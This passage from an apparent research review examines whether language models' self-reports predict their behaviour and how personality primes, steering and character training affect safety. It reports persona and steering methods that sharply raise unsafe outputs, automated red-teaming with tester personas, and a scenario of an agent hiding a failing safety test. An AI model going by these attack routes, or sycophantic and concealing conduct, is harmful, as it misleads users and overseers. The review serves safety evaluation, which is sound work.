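Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two ways in which self-reports and behaviour could agree. One is a common cause, such as a lasting tendency that training may give a model and that affects both its answers and its actions. In that case, self-reports and behaviour should still agree when measured in separate conversations, and removing the questionnaire should have little effect on behaviour.

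The other possibility is priming, in which the questionnaire text affects what the model does next. If so, the agreement should weaken when the text is gone, and average behaviour should change and depend on which version of the questionnaire the model saw.

The sycophancy results fit priming well. Models gave way on 0% of dilemmas after the questionnaire version about independent judgement, 43% after the version about deferring and 55% with no questionnaire. In the card task, they turned over an average of 8.1 cards after the loss-averse version, 18.9 after the gain-seeking version and 8.9 with no questionnaire.

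Such effects are unsurprising, because a model that rates the statement "I am committed to following" a gain-seeking strategy has just read a description of how to play and may have agreed to follow it.

But the questionnaires didn't work simply as instructions. Models deferred less after the version about deferring than they did with no questionnaire, whereas an instruction to defer should have made them defer more. The Big Five questionnaire mentions no policy, yet it cut the rate of giving way from 55% to 17% and raised the average number of cards from 8.9 to 13.2. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that any self-report makes related traits and values more prominent in the conversation.

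A simpler possible explanation is that any preceding question changes what a model does. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) found a similar effect inside eight small and medium-sized models, using trained probes that estimate a state such as happiness or impulsivity from a model's activations. Asking a model to rate its state moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking how long its last response was. The ratings were also much more closely related to the probe reading after the question than to the reading before it. Kocielnik and colleagues could have tested this explanation with an unrelated questionnaire of the same length.

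People show a milder form of this effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking people about their intentions changed their later behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations on average. A later meta-analysis, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an effect of only 0.06 for questionnaires.

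Showing a model its own stated values does not always make its choices match them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its system prompt. This had an inconsistent and often negative effect on agreement between the model's stated values and its choices.

The same-session design also can't show whether the questions or the model's answers prime its behaviour. An experimenter could test this by replacing the model's ratings with opposite ones before the task. If the model then acted in line with the false ratings, it would be staying consistent with what it had apparently said, but if its behaviour didn't change, the wording of the questions would be the more likely cause.

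### How much the correlations show

In every task except the card task, the ratings and behaviour scores form two separate clusters, one for each version of the questionnaire. The correlation mostly reflects the gap between these clusters, as in the earlier example that pooled primed and unprimed runs. It doesn't show that a model acts more in line with a policy when it endorses that policy slightly more strongly.

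Suppose ratings and behaviour scores are both higher for one version than for the other, but are unrelated within each version. The overall correlation is

r = ab / √((1 + a²)(1 + b²))

where a and b are half the gap in ratings and half the gap in behaviour, measured in standard deviations within a version. If both gaps are 2 standard deviations, a and b are 1 and r is 0.5. For honesty, the average gaps were 4.67 in attitude ratings and 2.28 in behaviour, which would give about 0.69. That is close to the observed 0.67, although the match is only rough because those averages ignore the direction of each model's gap.

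A gap between versions is still some evidence that a model's answers match its behaviour, as when its answers favour independence over deference and it then acts more independently. But the data are closer to a single comparison repeated 27 times than to 54 separate observations.

The reported intervals are therefore too narrow. For honesty, the main analysis gives a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.72, but a regression that allows for repeated runs of the same model gives a standardised slope of 0.47, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.89. The corresponding intervals for intention in the sycophancy and card tasks also exclude zero, so the same-session link is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

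The count of significant results has the same problem. Kocielnik and colleagues report that 41 of 77 correlations were significant in the expected direction, compared with the 2.5% that chance would produce. But with two well-separated clusters, nearly every correlation will be significant, and about half will be positive by chance. Outside the bias test, 33 were significantly positive and 9 significantly negative, which is better than an even split but much less striking than the comparison with 2.5%.

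The researchers also compared the two versions directly. For each setting, they calculated how much more a model endorsed one policy than the other, and how much its behaviour differed between the two versions. These differences correlated at 0.46 in the card task but at −0.02 for sycophancy. The card task therefore has the best support on this check, although its result was the weakest of the three positive results in the main analysis. For honesty the correlation was −0.37, but the researchers argue, reasonably, that it can't be interpreted because the two honesty policies aren't opposites. This leaves honesty, the strongest headline result, without this check.

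### Was the Big Five comparison fair?

The specific questionnaire had two versions, which could create differences in both ratings and behaviour. The Big Five questionnaire had only one, so its scores varied only with the neutral settings, the same weakness as in the regressions by Han and colleagues. When the researchers repeated the Big Five questionnaire under the same setting in another session, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.01 for openness to 0.10 for neuroticism, so the variation was almost entirely noise.

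Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and defend it on the grounds that a specific questionnaire has to name the behaviour. But a questionnaire can name a behaviour without naming two contrasting policies. A fairer test would either use only one version of the specific questionnaire or give the models high-trait and low-trait primes before the Big Five.

The claim that same-session correlations reached the human level has a related problem, because the human figure of 0.47 comes from comparing different people, whereas these correlations compare runs of one model. Comparing the 11 models' averages is closer to the human design. In that comparison, only one of the seven links between planned-behaviour ratings and behaviour was significant, compared with two of the eight Big Five links. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks, as expected, but models with higher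 openness scores unexpectedly showed more bias. Eleven models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the specific questionnaire has no clear advantage for choosing between models.

Other evidence suggests that specific questions aren't enough by themselves to predict behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits that vary between chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. The models answered each question in a separate conversation. People then rated the models' replies to ordinary requests.

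The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models its interval included zero. For guardedness, or caution about requests, the correlation was −0.14, even though human raters and AI judges largely agreed about which models were guarded. These questions suit language models better than the Big Five does, but they still cover general habits rather than a particular task in the next 20 rounds, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for narrower questions.

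### The inverse bias result

In the bias test, models that endorsed unbiased categorisation didn't behave accordingly, and the correlation was strongly negative. Kocielnik and colleagues included this test as a negative control, reasoning that people can't deliberately control automatic associations, so these shouldn't follow intentions. They still count the test's negative correlations as consistent with theory, and these make up 8 of their 41 successes. Their average of 0.25 counts the same results as negative.

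They justify the count by noting that some people who try to suppress a bias end up showing more of it. But they also say that such reversals are only occasional, and that the usual correlation in humans is weakly positive. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* lists correlations between self-ratings and implicit association tests of 0.31 for race, 0.63 for politics and 0.13 for self-esteem, so a correlation of −0.59 is surprising.

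The scoring alone could produce a negative correlation, without the model suppressing anything. Suppose a model gives equally stereotyped answers after both versions, and these score 0.8 for matching the policy of fast, intuitive categorisation and 0.2 for matching the unbiased policy. If the model rates the unbiased policy 6 out of 7 and the intuitive one 4, the higher rating goes with the lower score, and the correlation is −1.

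The data fit this explanation. Ratings differed a lot between the versions, while behaviour barely changed (stability 0.98). The comparison of differences, which uses the unadjusted bias score, gave a weak positive correlation of 0.16. The models endorse fairness while giving stereotyped answers, which matters to anyone auditing them, but these results are little evidence that stronger intentions go with more bias.

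### Do personas restore the link?

Kocielnik and colleagues also replaced the neutral settings with 30 personas, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. A persona might give a model a more lasting identity, so that its answers would match its actions even in separate conversations.

The personas made self-reports more stable. The correlation between a model's intention ratings in the two conditions rose from 0.53 to 0.67. For openness, it rose from 0.01 to 0.61, but for conscientiousness it hardly changed.

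No model that had lost the link between self-reports and behaviour regained it. In separate sessions, the correlation for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and that for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The two models that had kept a clear link still had one, but it was weaker. Evidently, self-reports can be stable without predicting behaviour.

This was a test of prediction, so it doesn't show that personas leave behaviour unchanged. The personas were also a weak test of the traits involved, because the researchers chose them for differences in vocabulary. A discus thrower has no obvious reason to be more or less sycophantic than a bus driver. Planned-behaviour ratings varied only 12–27% more with the personas than under the neutral settings, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Personas written to differ in caution or deference would have been more likely to reveal a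 link.

### Looking for a common cause inside the model

Activation steering allows a more direct test, because researchers can make the same internal change during the questionnaire and the task without adding shared text to the conversation. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two questionnaires and two tasks, the card task and a game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it.

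If one internal tendency controls both self-reports and behaviour, strengthening it should change both. Directions derived from descriptions of risk-taking people changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none. Directions derived from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had weak and inconsistent effects on self-reports. They also had only 7% as much effect on the other task, so they don't seem to represent a general appetite for risk.

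Directions derived from task instructions, such as to turn over as many cards as possible, often changed both. But much of their effect on behaviour came from surface cues, such as a preference for larger numbers, and only 32% of that effect remained after the researchers removed these cues.

The researchers could also combine two directions to make a model describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse. These attempts succeeded 69–89% of the time, depending on the model.

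This is good evidence against a single mechanism controlling both self-reported risk-taking and risk-taking behaviour in these models. The two could still vary together in ordinary use if training shaped their separate mechanisms. Self-reported risk-taking was also only weakly linked to behaviour when the two were measured in separate sessions, so the same experiment on honesty, in a model like Llama 3.3 70B, would be a stronger test of the common-cause explanation.

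## What can red teams learn by giving a model a personality?

Red teams, the people who look for unsafe behaviour in a model, can use a personality prime to show that a harmful behaviour is possible, but not to measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. If the model behaves safely under a prime, that is little evidence of safety unless the team knows that the prime changes behaviour in that kind of task.

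Red teams can prime the tested model with a persona to see which behaviours it can produce, or they can give the persona to another model that plays the user or tester, to widen the range of requests. In the second case, the tested model keeps its ordinary instructions, so any failure is one that a real user could also cause.

### Safety tests under Big Five primes

Besides rewording their conscientiousness primes, Fitz and colleagues set each Big Five trait to low, medium or high in five models. They then ran TruthfulQA and four other sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU tests general knowledge, WMDP tests knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and ETHICS tests five kinds of moral judgement. In the fourth set, a sycophancy test, a user challenges the model's answer to a factual question.

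Low conscientiousness and low agreeableness had the largest effects. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without a prime. "Everyday morality" is the part of ETHICS that asks whether ordinary acts are wrong.

| Model | MMLU, low conscientiousness | TruthfulQA, low conscientiousness | Everyday morality, low conscientiousness | MMLU, low agreeableness | TruthfulQA, low agreeableness | Everyday morality, low agreeableness |
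|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −16.8 | −38.8 | −32.7 | −0.8 | −2.7 | −30.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | −8.0 | −28.2 | −21.8 | −4.4 | −14.3 | −28.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −4.6 | +1.0 | −11.7 | −10.9 | −1.9 | −20.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −2.7 | −12.2 | −4.8 | −1.4 | −2.7 | −20.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −1.1 | −5.2 | −4.5 | −1.8 | −3.1 | −32.0 |

Fitz and colleagues write that low conscientiousness lowered the safety test scores of GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick by 20 to 40 points. Their figures support this for the first two models, but Maverick's largest drop was 12 points.

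The collapse in GPT-4.1's ETHICS scores looks more like the carelessness described in its prime than like bad morals. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50% right, and GPT-4.1 scored 46% on duties, 52% on justice and 48% on well-being when primed for low conscientiousness.

Low agreeableness had a narrower effect. GPT-4.1's scores on duties, justice and virtue fell by less than two points, but its score on everyday morality fell to 41%. A score below 50% suggests that the model often gave the opposite of its usual answer, although unreadable answers could also lower it. The adjectives for low agreeableness include "immoral" and "dishonest", so a model that gets moral questions wrong is close to following an instruction.

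The same low-agreeableness prime made all five models less likely to change their answers when challenged. Llama 3 70B changed its answer 6% of the time, down from 79%. A red team that tested only sycophancy would therefore have judged low agreeableness safe. Low conscientiousness had the opposite effect on GPT-4.1, raising its rate from 10% to 99%.

High extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores in every model, by 3 to 9 points. Setting all five traits to medium raised scores in every model, by 2 to 12 points. So even a bland personality description can change a safety score, which is a reason for red teams to include one as a comparison.

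### Did safety scores move apart from ability?

Some critics argue that many safety tests mostly measure general ability, so developers can present more capable models as safer ones. Fitz and colleagues reply that personality can change safety scores while ability stays the same. The low-agreeableness results support this, since scores on everyday morality fell by 20 to 32 points while MMLU changed by less than two points in three of the five models. But safety scores could still rise with ability in unprimed models.

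Low conscientiousness lowered both kinds of score in GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B. How much it reduces ability in general is unclear, because Fitz and colleagues report two different figures for the average MMLU gap between high and low conscientiousness in their analysis of reworded prompts, 14.6 points in a worked example and 4.0 points in a table.

They also count lower WMDP scores as a loss of safety, although a lower score means that the model displayed less dangerous knowledge. GPT-4.1's biology score fell from 86% without a prime to 70% with one, but the model still had the knowledge, so it hadn't become safer either. A team measuring dangerous knowledge should therefore use the highest score across conditions, since a careless persona can hide what a model knows.

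Self-report scores did not reflect a large difference in how two of the primes affected benchmark performance. GPT-4.1 rated its conscientiousness at 1.10 under the low-conscientiousness prime, and at 1.17 when the prime also specified low agreeableness and high extraversion. But it scored 68% on MMLU under one prime and 84% under the other, and 44% and 74% on TruthfulQA.

### Harmful requests and changes of method

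Several research groups have found that persona prompts can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 25 Big Five and Dark Triad personas on about 380 safety prompts. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses 3.3% of the time without a persona and 17.3% of the time on average with one. Low conscientiousness was among the riskiest settings, with unsafe rates of 35% to 47% across four models. The risk rankings of the personas were similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96.

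When Li and colleagues added five harmless sample conversations to the persona prompts, Gemma 3 27B's average unsafe rate fell from 31.6% to 2.8%, while Qwen3.5 27B's fell only from 28.9% to 23.0%. A team that tested Gemma only with prompts that included these conversations would have concluded that personas posed little risk.

Activation steering gave a different ranking. In Llama 3.1 8B, a persona high in conscientiousness and agreeableness had an unsafe rate of 3.8% when the researchers prompted the model with it and 81.8% when they steered the model towards the same traits. The gap remained when they matched the two methods for how strongly the persona showed in harmless replies. The other three models in the main comparison were fairly safe under steering, with average unsafe rates of 4% to 11%.

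These steering results matter most for open models and for developers who adjust personality this way, because ordinary users of a closed model can't change its activations. They also mean a developer who moves from prompting to steering has to repeat the safety tests.

Personas can also make a model look safer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of attacks refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Such a persona could be useful in a product, but in a test it would hide failures that occur without it.

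### Personas for automated testers

In automated red teaming, a language model typically rewrites harmful requests until some succeed. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had the rewriting model write as a particular person, and reported that this raised the success rate by up to 144%.

The follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), reports more modest results. It tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared personas with an existing method that varies only the type of risk and the style of attack. Some personas were experts in causing trouble and others were ordinary users. The researchers wrote four by hand and had a model generate the rest to suit each request. The diversity score is higher when the requests share fewer words.

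| Persona of the tester | Attacks that succeeded | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Requests written with expert personas exposed more failures, and generated personas of either kind made the requests more varied. But a yoga instructor persona can raise the diversity score through its vocabulary without revealing a new kind of failure, so counting distinct failures would be a better measure. GPT-4o wrote the requests, judged the responses and was one of the models under test, so any blind spots in its judgement would affect every row of the results.

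Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes attacks succeed, while details such as age and family make them varied. This is plausible, but the expert and ordinary personas differed in both respects. Giving the yoga instructor the strategist's motive would test this directly. None of these personas was a Big Five profile, so we can infer little about personality traits from the results.

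The researchers also watched 11 practitioners use the method. Those who spent more effort editing the generated requests had more successes (r = 0.79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68). The sessions were short, so writing another persona left less time for editing. Participants said that the personas suggested attacks they wouldn't have thought of, but one said that most of the requests sounded like an outsider describing a group. Deng and colleagues recommend reporting the personas that produced no harm as well, because the aim is to check that a model is safe for everyone, not to rank identities by how well they attack.

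Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, did use Big Five profiles. They gave 32 simulated users different traits, jobs and levels of expertise, and had each one hold conversations on 15 tasks and note any problems. These were mostly problems of quality, such as ignoring a detail the user had supplied. The number of distinct issues grew with the number of testers, N, roughly as

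issues = 7.8 × N^0.69

Doubling the panel of testers with personas found about 61% more issues. With 32 identical testers and no personas, the exponent was 0.67, so doubling the panel found about 59% more. Personality therefore did not explain why more testers kept finding new problems.

A smaller experiment with 96 sessions did find an advantage for detailed personas, which produced 13.2 observations per session, compared with 9.0 for simple persona prompts and 8.6 for no persona. However, using the same tester eight times produced 12.8. If that tester had the same detailed design, which seems likely, most of the gain came from the detail rather than the variety of personalities.

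Jung and Na also ran a behavioural check. More agreeable testers gained more trust during conversations (r = 0.75), and more neurotic ones became more frustrated (r = 0.76). But their software used the Big Five profile to update each tester's trust and frustration after every turn, so these correlations are partly built in. It would have been better to check whether neurotic testers complained more or gave up sooner.

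### What a failure shows, and what a pass shows

A failure under a prime shows that the model can produce the behaviour and that its training hasn't reliably prevented it. To estimate how often this would happen in use, a team also needs the failure rate without the prime (p₀) and the share of relevant conversations that contain something like the prime (q). If p₁ is the rate with the prime, then

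overall rate = (1 − q) × p₀ + q × p₁

For the low-conscientiousness persona in Llama 3.1 8B, p₀ was 3.3% and p₁ was 41.4%. If one harmful request in a thousand came with this persona, the overall rate would be 3.34%, barely above p₀. But somebody trying to misuse the model can add the persona every time, and a company can build one into its product. In those cases q is close to 1, and p₁ is the relevant rate.

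For this reason, Fitz and colleagues go too far when they say that their findings call all reported safety results into question. An unprimed score is still evidence of how a model behaves without a prime, though it doesn't set a limit on what the model will do under other prompts.

A pass is harder to interpret. The low-conscientiousness prime lowered DeepSeek V3's self-reported conscientiousness from 3.37 to 1.27 and raised how often it gave way when challenged from 41% to 81%. Yet the model's score on everyday morality fell by less than five points. Its moral judgement may be robust, or carelessness may have little to do with those questions. The other results can't settle which, because a prime that works on one task may not work on another.

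The number of runs also limits what a pass can show. If a model fails in none of n independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100 runs without a failure, that upper bound is about 3%, and it applies only to situations like the ones tested.

### A test protocol

Suppose a coding agent has to release software by a deadline, and one safety test is failing. The unsafe action is to release the software without telling anyone about the failure. A red team wants to know whether low conscientiousness makes the agent more likely to do this.

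The team should first test whether the personality prime changes the agent's behaviour on a harmless version of the task, for example whether it skips a tedious formatting check. One prompt isn't enough. Contreras used four everyday requests for each trait and repeated each one five times, which is a reasonable minimum.

The team would then run the release task under several prompts, including the controls already described for separating a trait from its wording.

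| Prompt | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The agent's ordinary instructions | How often the failure occurs without a prime |
| A name and a job, but no traits | Whether any persona has an effect |
| "Lazy", "negligent" and similar adjectives | Whether the agent can reach the behaviour |
| Several neutral paraphrases of the same trait | Whether the effect depends on disapproving words |
| High conscientiousness | Whether the opposite trait reduces failures |
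| A direct order to skip checks and finish quickly | Whether the prime does more than an instruction |

A failure that occurs only with the loaded adjectives is still a vulnerability, even if the trait isn't the cause. If the direct order causes just as many failures, the developer should probably work on how the agent handles bad instructions before working on its character. Testing the agent's ability under each prompt would show whether it released the software because it didn't understand the test result.

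The team should also test the same choice in different settings, such as a laboratory report with a missing control or accounts that don't balance. It should note any behavioural anchors in the prime, especially words that name the unsafe action. At least one setting should let the agent use tools, because a multiple-choice answer about releasing software isn't the same as releasing it.

These comparisons need more runs than most persona experiments have used. Detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 6% with 80% probability takes about 380 independent runs per prompt. Repeating one scenario 380 times wouldn't be enough, since the runs would share its peculiarities.

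Teams that try many personas should also retest the worst one on new scenarios. If 25 personas all had a true failure rate of 5% and each had 100 runs, the worst would typically show nine or ten failures by chance. It would also help to run the test on a model known to behave badly, such as one fine-tuned on Dark Triad questionnaire answers. If the test doesn't detect a problem there, it probably isn't sensitive enough to rule out problems in another model.

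Red teams should compare simulated users who have personas with an equal number of testers who don't. People should confirm the failures and group them by cause, so that 20 versions of one problem don't count as 20 discoveries. The team can then remove the personal details from each request that caused a failure and try it again. If the model still fails, the persona helped to find the problem but isn't needed to cause it.

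## Does training a character into a model work better than a prompt?

A persona lasts better when it is trained into a model than when it is prompted. Training doesn't reliably produce a stronger trait, though, and it can change behaviour the developer never meant to change. Most tests of trained characters measure how a model talks or describes itself, so few experiments compare what trained and prompted models choose.

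Unlike a personality prime, a trained character should persist when the prompt doesn't mention it. Developers can teach traits through example dialogues, through written principles that a model follows when it generates training data, or through feedback on the model's answers. The fine-tuning on Dark Triad questionnaire answers resembled the first method but was cruder.

### Learning from dialogues

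Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-CHAT*, wanted training data that reflected how people with different traits write. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B on 846,304 Facebook posts, each paired with its author's Big Five scores. These "expert" models then helped a base model write replies in 10,000 social situations. For every possible next word, the program calculated

combined score = base score + γ × expert score

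where a larger γ gives the expert more influence. This produced 100,000 short dialogues, 20,000 for each trait, half showing the high end and half the low end.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and 70B on the dialogues in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the example replies. Preference optimisation teaches it to favour one reply over another, here a high-trait reply over a low-trait one in the same situation, or the reverse. The table compares both methods with prompting on the 70B model. The BFI columns average all five traits, and the reasoning columns average tests of social, mathematical, commonsense and general reasoning and of resistance to false claims.

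| Method | BFI, high traits | BFI, low traits | Reasoning, high neuroticism | Reasoning, low neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 5.0 | 1.6 | 42.0 | 54.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.0 | 1.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| Preference optimisation | 5.0 | 1.4 | 36.9 | 57.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training induces traits better than prompting does. The advantage is small, partly because prompting already produced the maximum score for high traits. In the 8B model, the gap between high and low scores on a longer questionnaire was about 2.4 points for all three methods.

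The trained models still received the trait's name and level in the prompt when they took the questionnaire. The comparison is therefore between a prompt alone and a prompt plus training, so it can't show whether the trait would persist without a prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning produced a slightly wider gap in the 70B model's self-reported neuroticism than the prompt did, but a much smaller gap in reasoning. After fine-tuning, the high and low versions scored 5.0 and 1.1 on neuroticism. Their reasoning scores differed by only 2.5 points, compared with 12.7 under the prompt.

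Supervised fine-tuning also raised the reasoning average above the untrained model's 54.5. Nearly all of the gain came from commonsense questions, where accuracy rose from 53.7% to about 79% after training on high traits and 78% after training on low ones. Because opposite traits produced nearly the same gain, it can't be attributed to either one. The training may instead have made the model better at answering in the expected format.

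### Learning from written principles

AI companies usually train a character into a model from a written description. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open version of this method. The study trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones.

The researchers first wrote a constitution for each persona, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered prompts with the constitution in its context, and the model being trained answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then used preference optimisation to train the smaller model to favour the larger one's answers.

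In the last step, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. The researchers then fine-tuned it on these texts, which often included details that weren't in the constitution.

They then tried to break the persona with eight instructions, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. A classifier used to identify the persona from the answers did best, on average, on the trained models. Models given a persona by a system prompt often went back to answering as an ordinary helpful assistant. Personas set by activation steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

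Another test began with an answer from the original model, then prompted the trained model with "tell me more". The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect identification, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the final training step on self-written data, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, so that step helped the character persist in a conversation that had started without it.

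These are good tests of persistence, but the classifier can recognise a persona from its style. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic, casual and poetic versions of Llama all refused, but in different words. Maiya and colleagues describe this as changing manner more than content, so the results don't show that the personas make different choices.

They also measured what they call revealed preferences. The model received two trait words, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and had to adopt one without saying which. Another model then judged which trait the reply showed. Training made the three models' rankings of about 150 traits more alike. For the loving persona, the average correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.87. This test is better than asking a model to rate itself, but it still measures a choice between ways of answering.

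Ability tests give some evidence that character training has unintended effects. Maiya and colleagues report notable losses only for the misaligned persona, whose constitution calls for misleading advice. But in Qwen, accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell from 54.7% to 47.9% for the "flourishing" persona, which is supposed to tell hard truths, and to 47.4% for the loving one, with standard errors of 1.2 points. The same personas changed Llama's score less and slightly raised Gemma's, so a constitution may lower accuracy in one model but not in another.

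### A trained attitude to risk

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested a trained trait on choices between gambles. They wanted agents that avoid long shots without refusing every risk, and defined the target with the function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is a sum in dollars. For a coin flip between $100 and nothing, the average utility is −0.684, the same as for a certain $38. The ideal agent therefore takes a sure $40 over the coin flip, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

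For each model, the teacher was a copy with a risk-averse constitution in its prompt. The student, which had no constitution in its prompt, learned to match the teacher's word probabilities on open-ended decisions. The researchers then tested the student on menus of numerical gambles, a format they had kept out of training.

The two Gemma students roughly matched their prompted teachers on these menus, while the two Qwen students improved much less. When the researchers changed the format, for example by embedding the decision in a larger task or requiring a tool call, the best Qwen students made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, more often than their prompted teachers. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of several students, but testing in only one format would have given the wrong impression of which models had learned the trait.

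Training can match a prompt on actual choices and sometimes beat it, but it can also miss the intended degree of the trait. Without a menu, the larger Gemma student was too cautious on every gamble near the point where it should have been indifferent. All four models also became more likely to say they preferred an immediate reward to a larger later one, a preference that was not part of the constitution.

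### When warmth changes the answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide the strongest evidence that training a model to adopt a manner can affect its behaviour, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They used GPT-4o to make the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer in tone without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

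The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, with 500 questions on each topic except conspiracy theories, which had 125. Some versions of the questions added a sentence about the user's feelings or one stating a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| Condition | Extra errors by warm models, percentage points |
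|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, but this range can only describe particular models or conditions. Only roughly 4 points of the 11-point increase in the third row reflect sycophancy, an extra tendency to agree with the user, because warm models' error rate was already about 7 points higher when the user stated no belief.

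The training targeted only tone, but it also made the models less accurate and changed whether they contradicted users. These effects appeared without a persona or questionnaire in the prompt during the test. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so a model that learns to be warm may also learn to be less honest. Putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt had similar but weaker and less consistent effects, so in this case training influenced behaviour more than prompting did, though in an undesirable way.

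Standard tests would not have revealed most of the problem. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the training data, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which is good evidence that tone mattered.

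Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three smaller models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with either the original answers or warm rewrites. Accuracy on the trivia, misconception and medical tests fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original answers and 5.9 points after training on the warm rewrites. They conclude that accuracy fell because the conversations differed too much from the test questions, and that warmth was not the root cause.

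The two results can both be right. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. The cold control covered only larger models. It also doesn't show how much harm warmth does by itself, because a cold style might improve accuracy and hide some of the damage from fine-tuning. A neutral rewrite by the same model would be a better control than either cold answers or the original ones.

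The reply is weaker on sycophancy because its untrained models already gave the sycophantic answer about 94–96% of the time, which left little room for the test to detect an increase.

Another of its experiments supports the original concern. Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set that matched the test tasks and compared uniform warmth with a tone suited to each task. Most scores held up better, but uniform warmth lowered scores on an honesty test by 9 to 23 points in all three models. Every model scored higher on that test with the tone suited to each task than with uniform warmth.

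Warmth doesn't have to increase sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested a prompt that asked for proportionate warmth and told models to hold their position under pressure. Sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra, with no increase in failures to acknowledge users' feelings. A purely factual prompt reduced sycophancy further but made those failures much more common. Training data could presumably combine warmth and disagreement in the same way.

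### Steering as an alternative

A common form of activation steering uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain description of a trait and finds its direction by subtracting averages:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Developers can subtract this direction to suppress a trait, or monitor it to see whether training is changing the trait. This work measures how strongly the trait shows in the model's text, not how the model acts in a task.

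In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) argue that earlier comparisons may have made steering look weak by testing too narrow a range of strengths. They increased the strength until the text stopped being fluent, then compared the best setting with the portrait prompts of Jiang and colleagues. Steering produced stronger Big Five traits than the prompts did in 11 of 14 models, and combining the two beat either method alone in 13.

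The outcomes were a Big Five questionnaire and open-ended situational judgement tests. In the judgement tests, the model completed a sentence beginning "I would", and GPT-5.1 rated the answer. Steering's advantage over prompting was in these written intentions, so it doesn't show that steering would change a model's choices more than prompting would.

Steering one trait also moved the others. The average absolute correlation between the target trait and the other four was 0.4 in Qwen3 8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. A correlation measures how consistently the traits moved together, although Blas and colleagues describe it as the amount the other traits moved.

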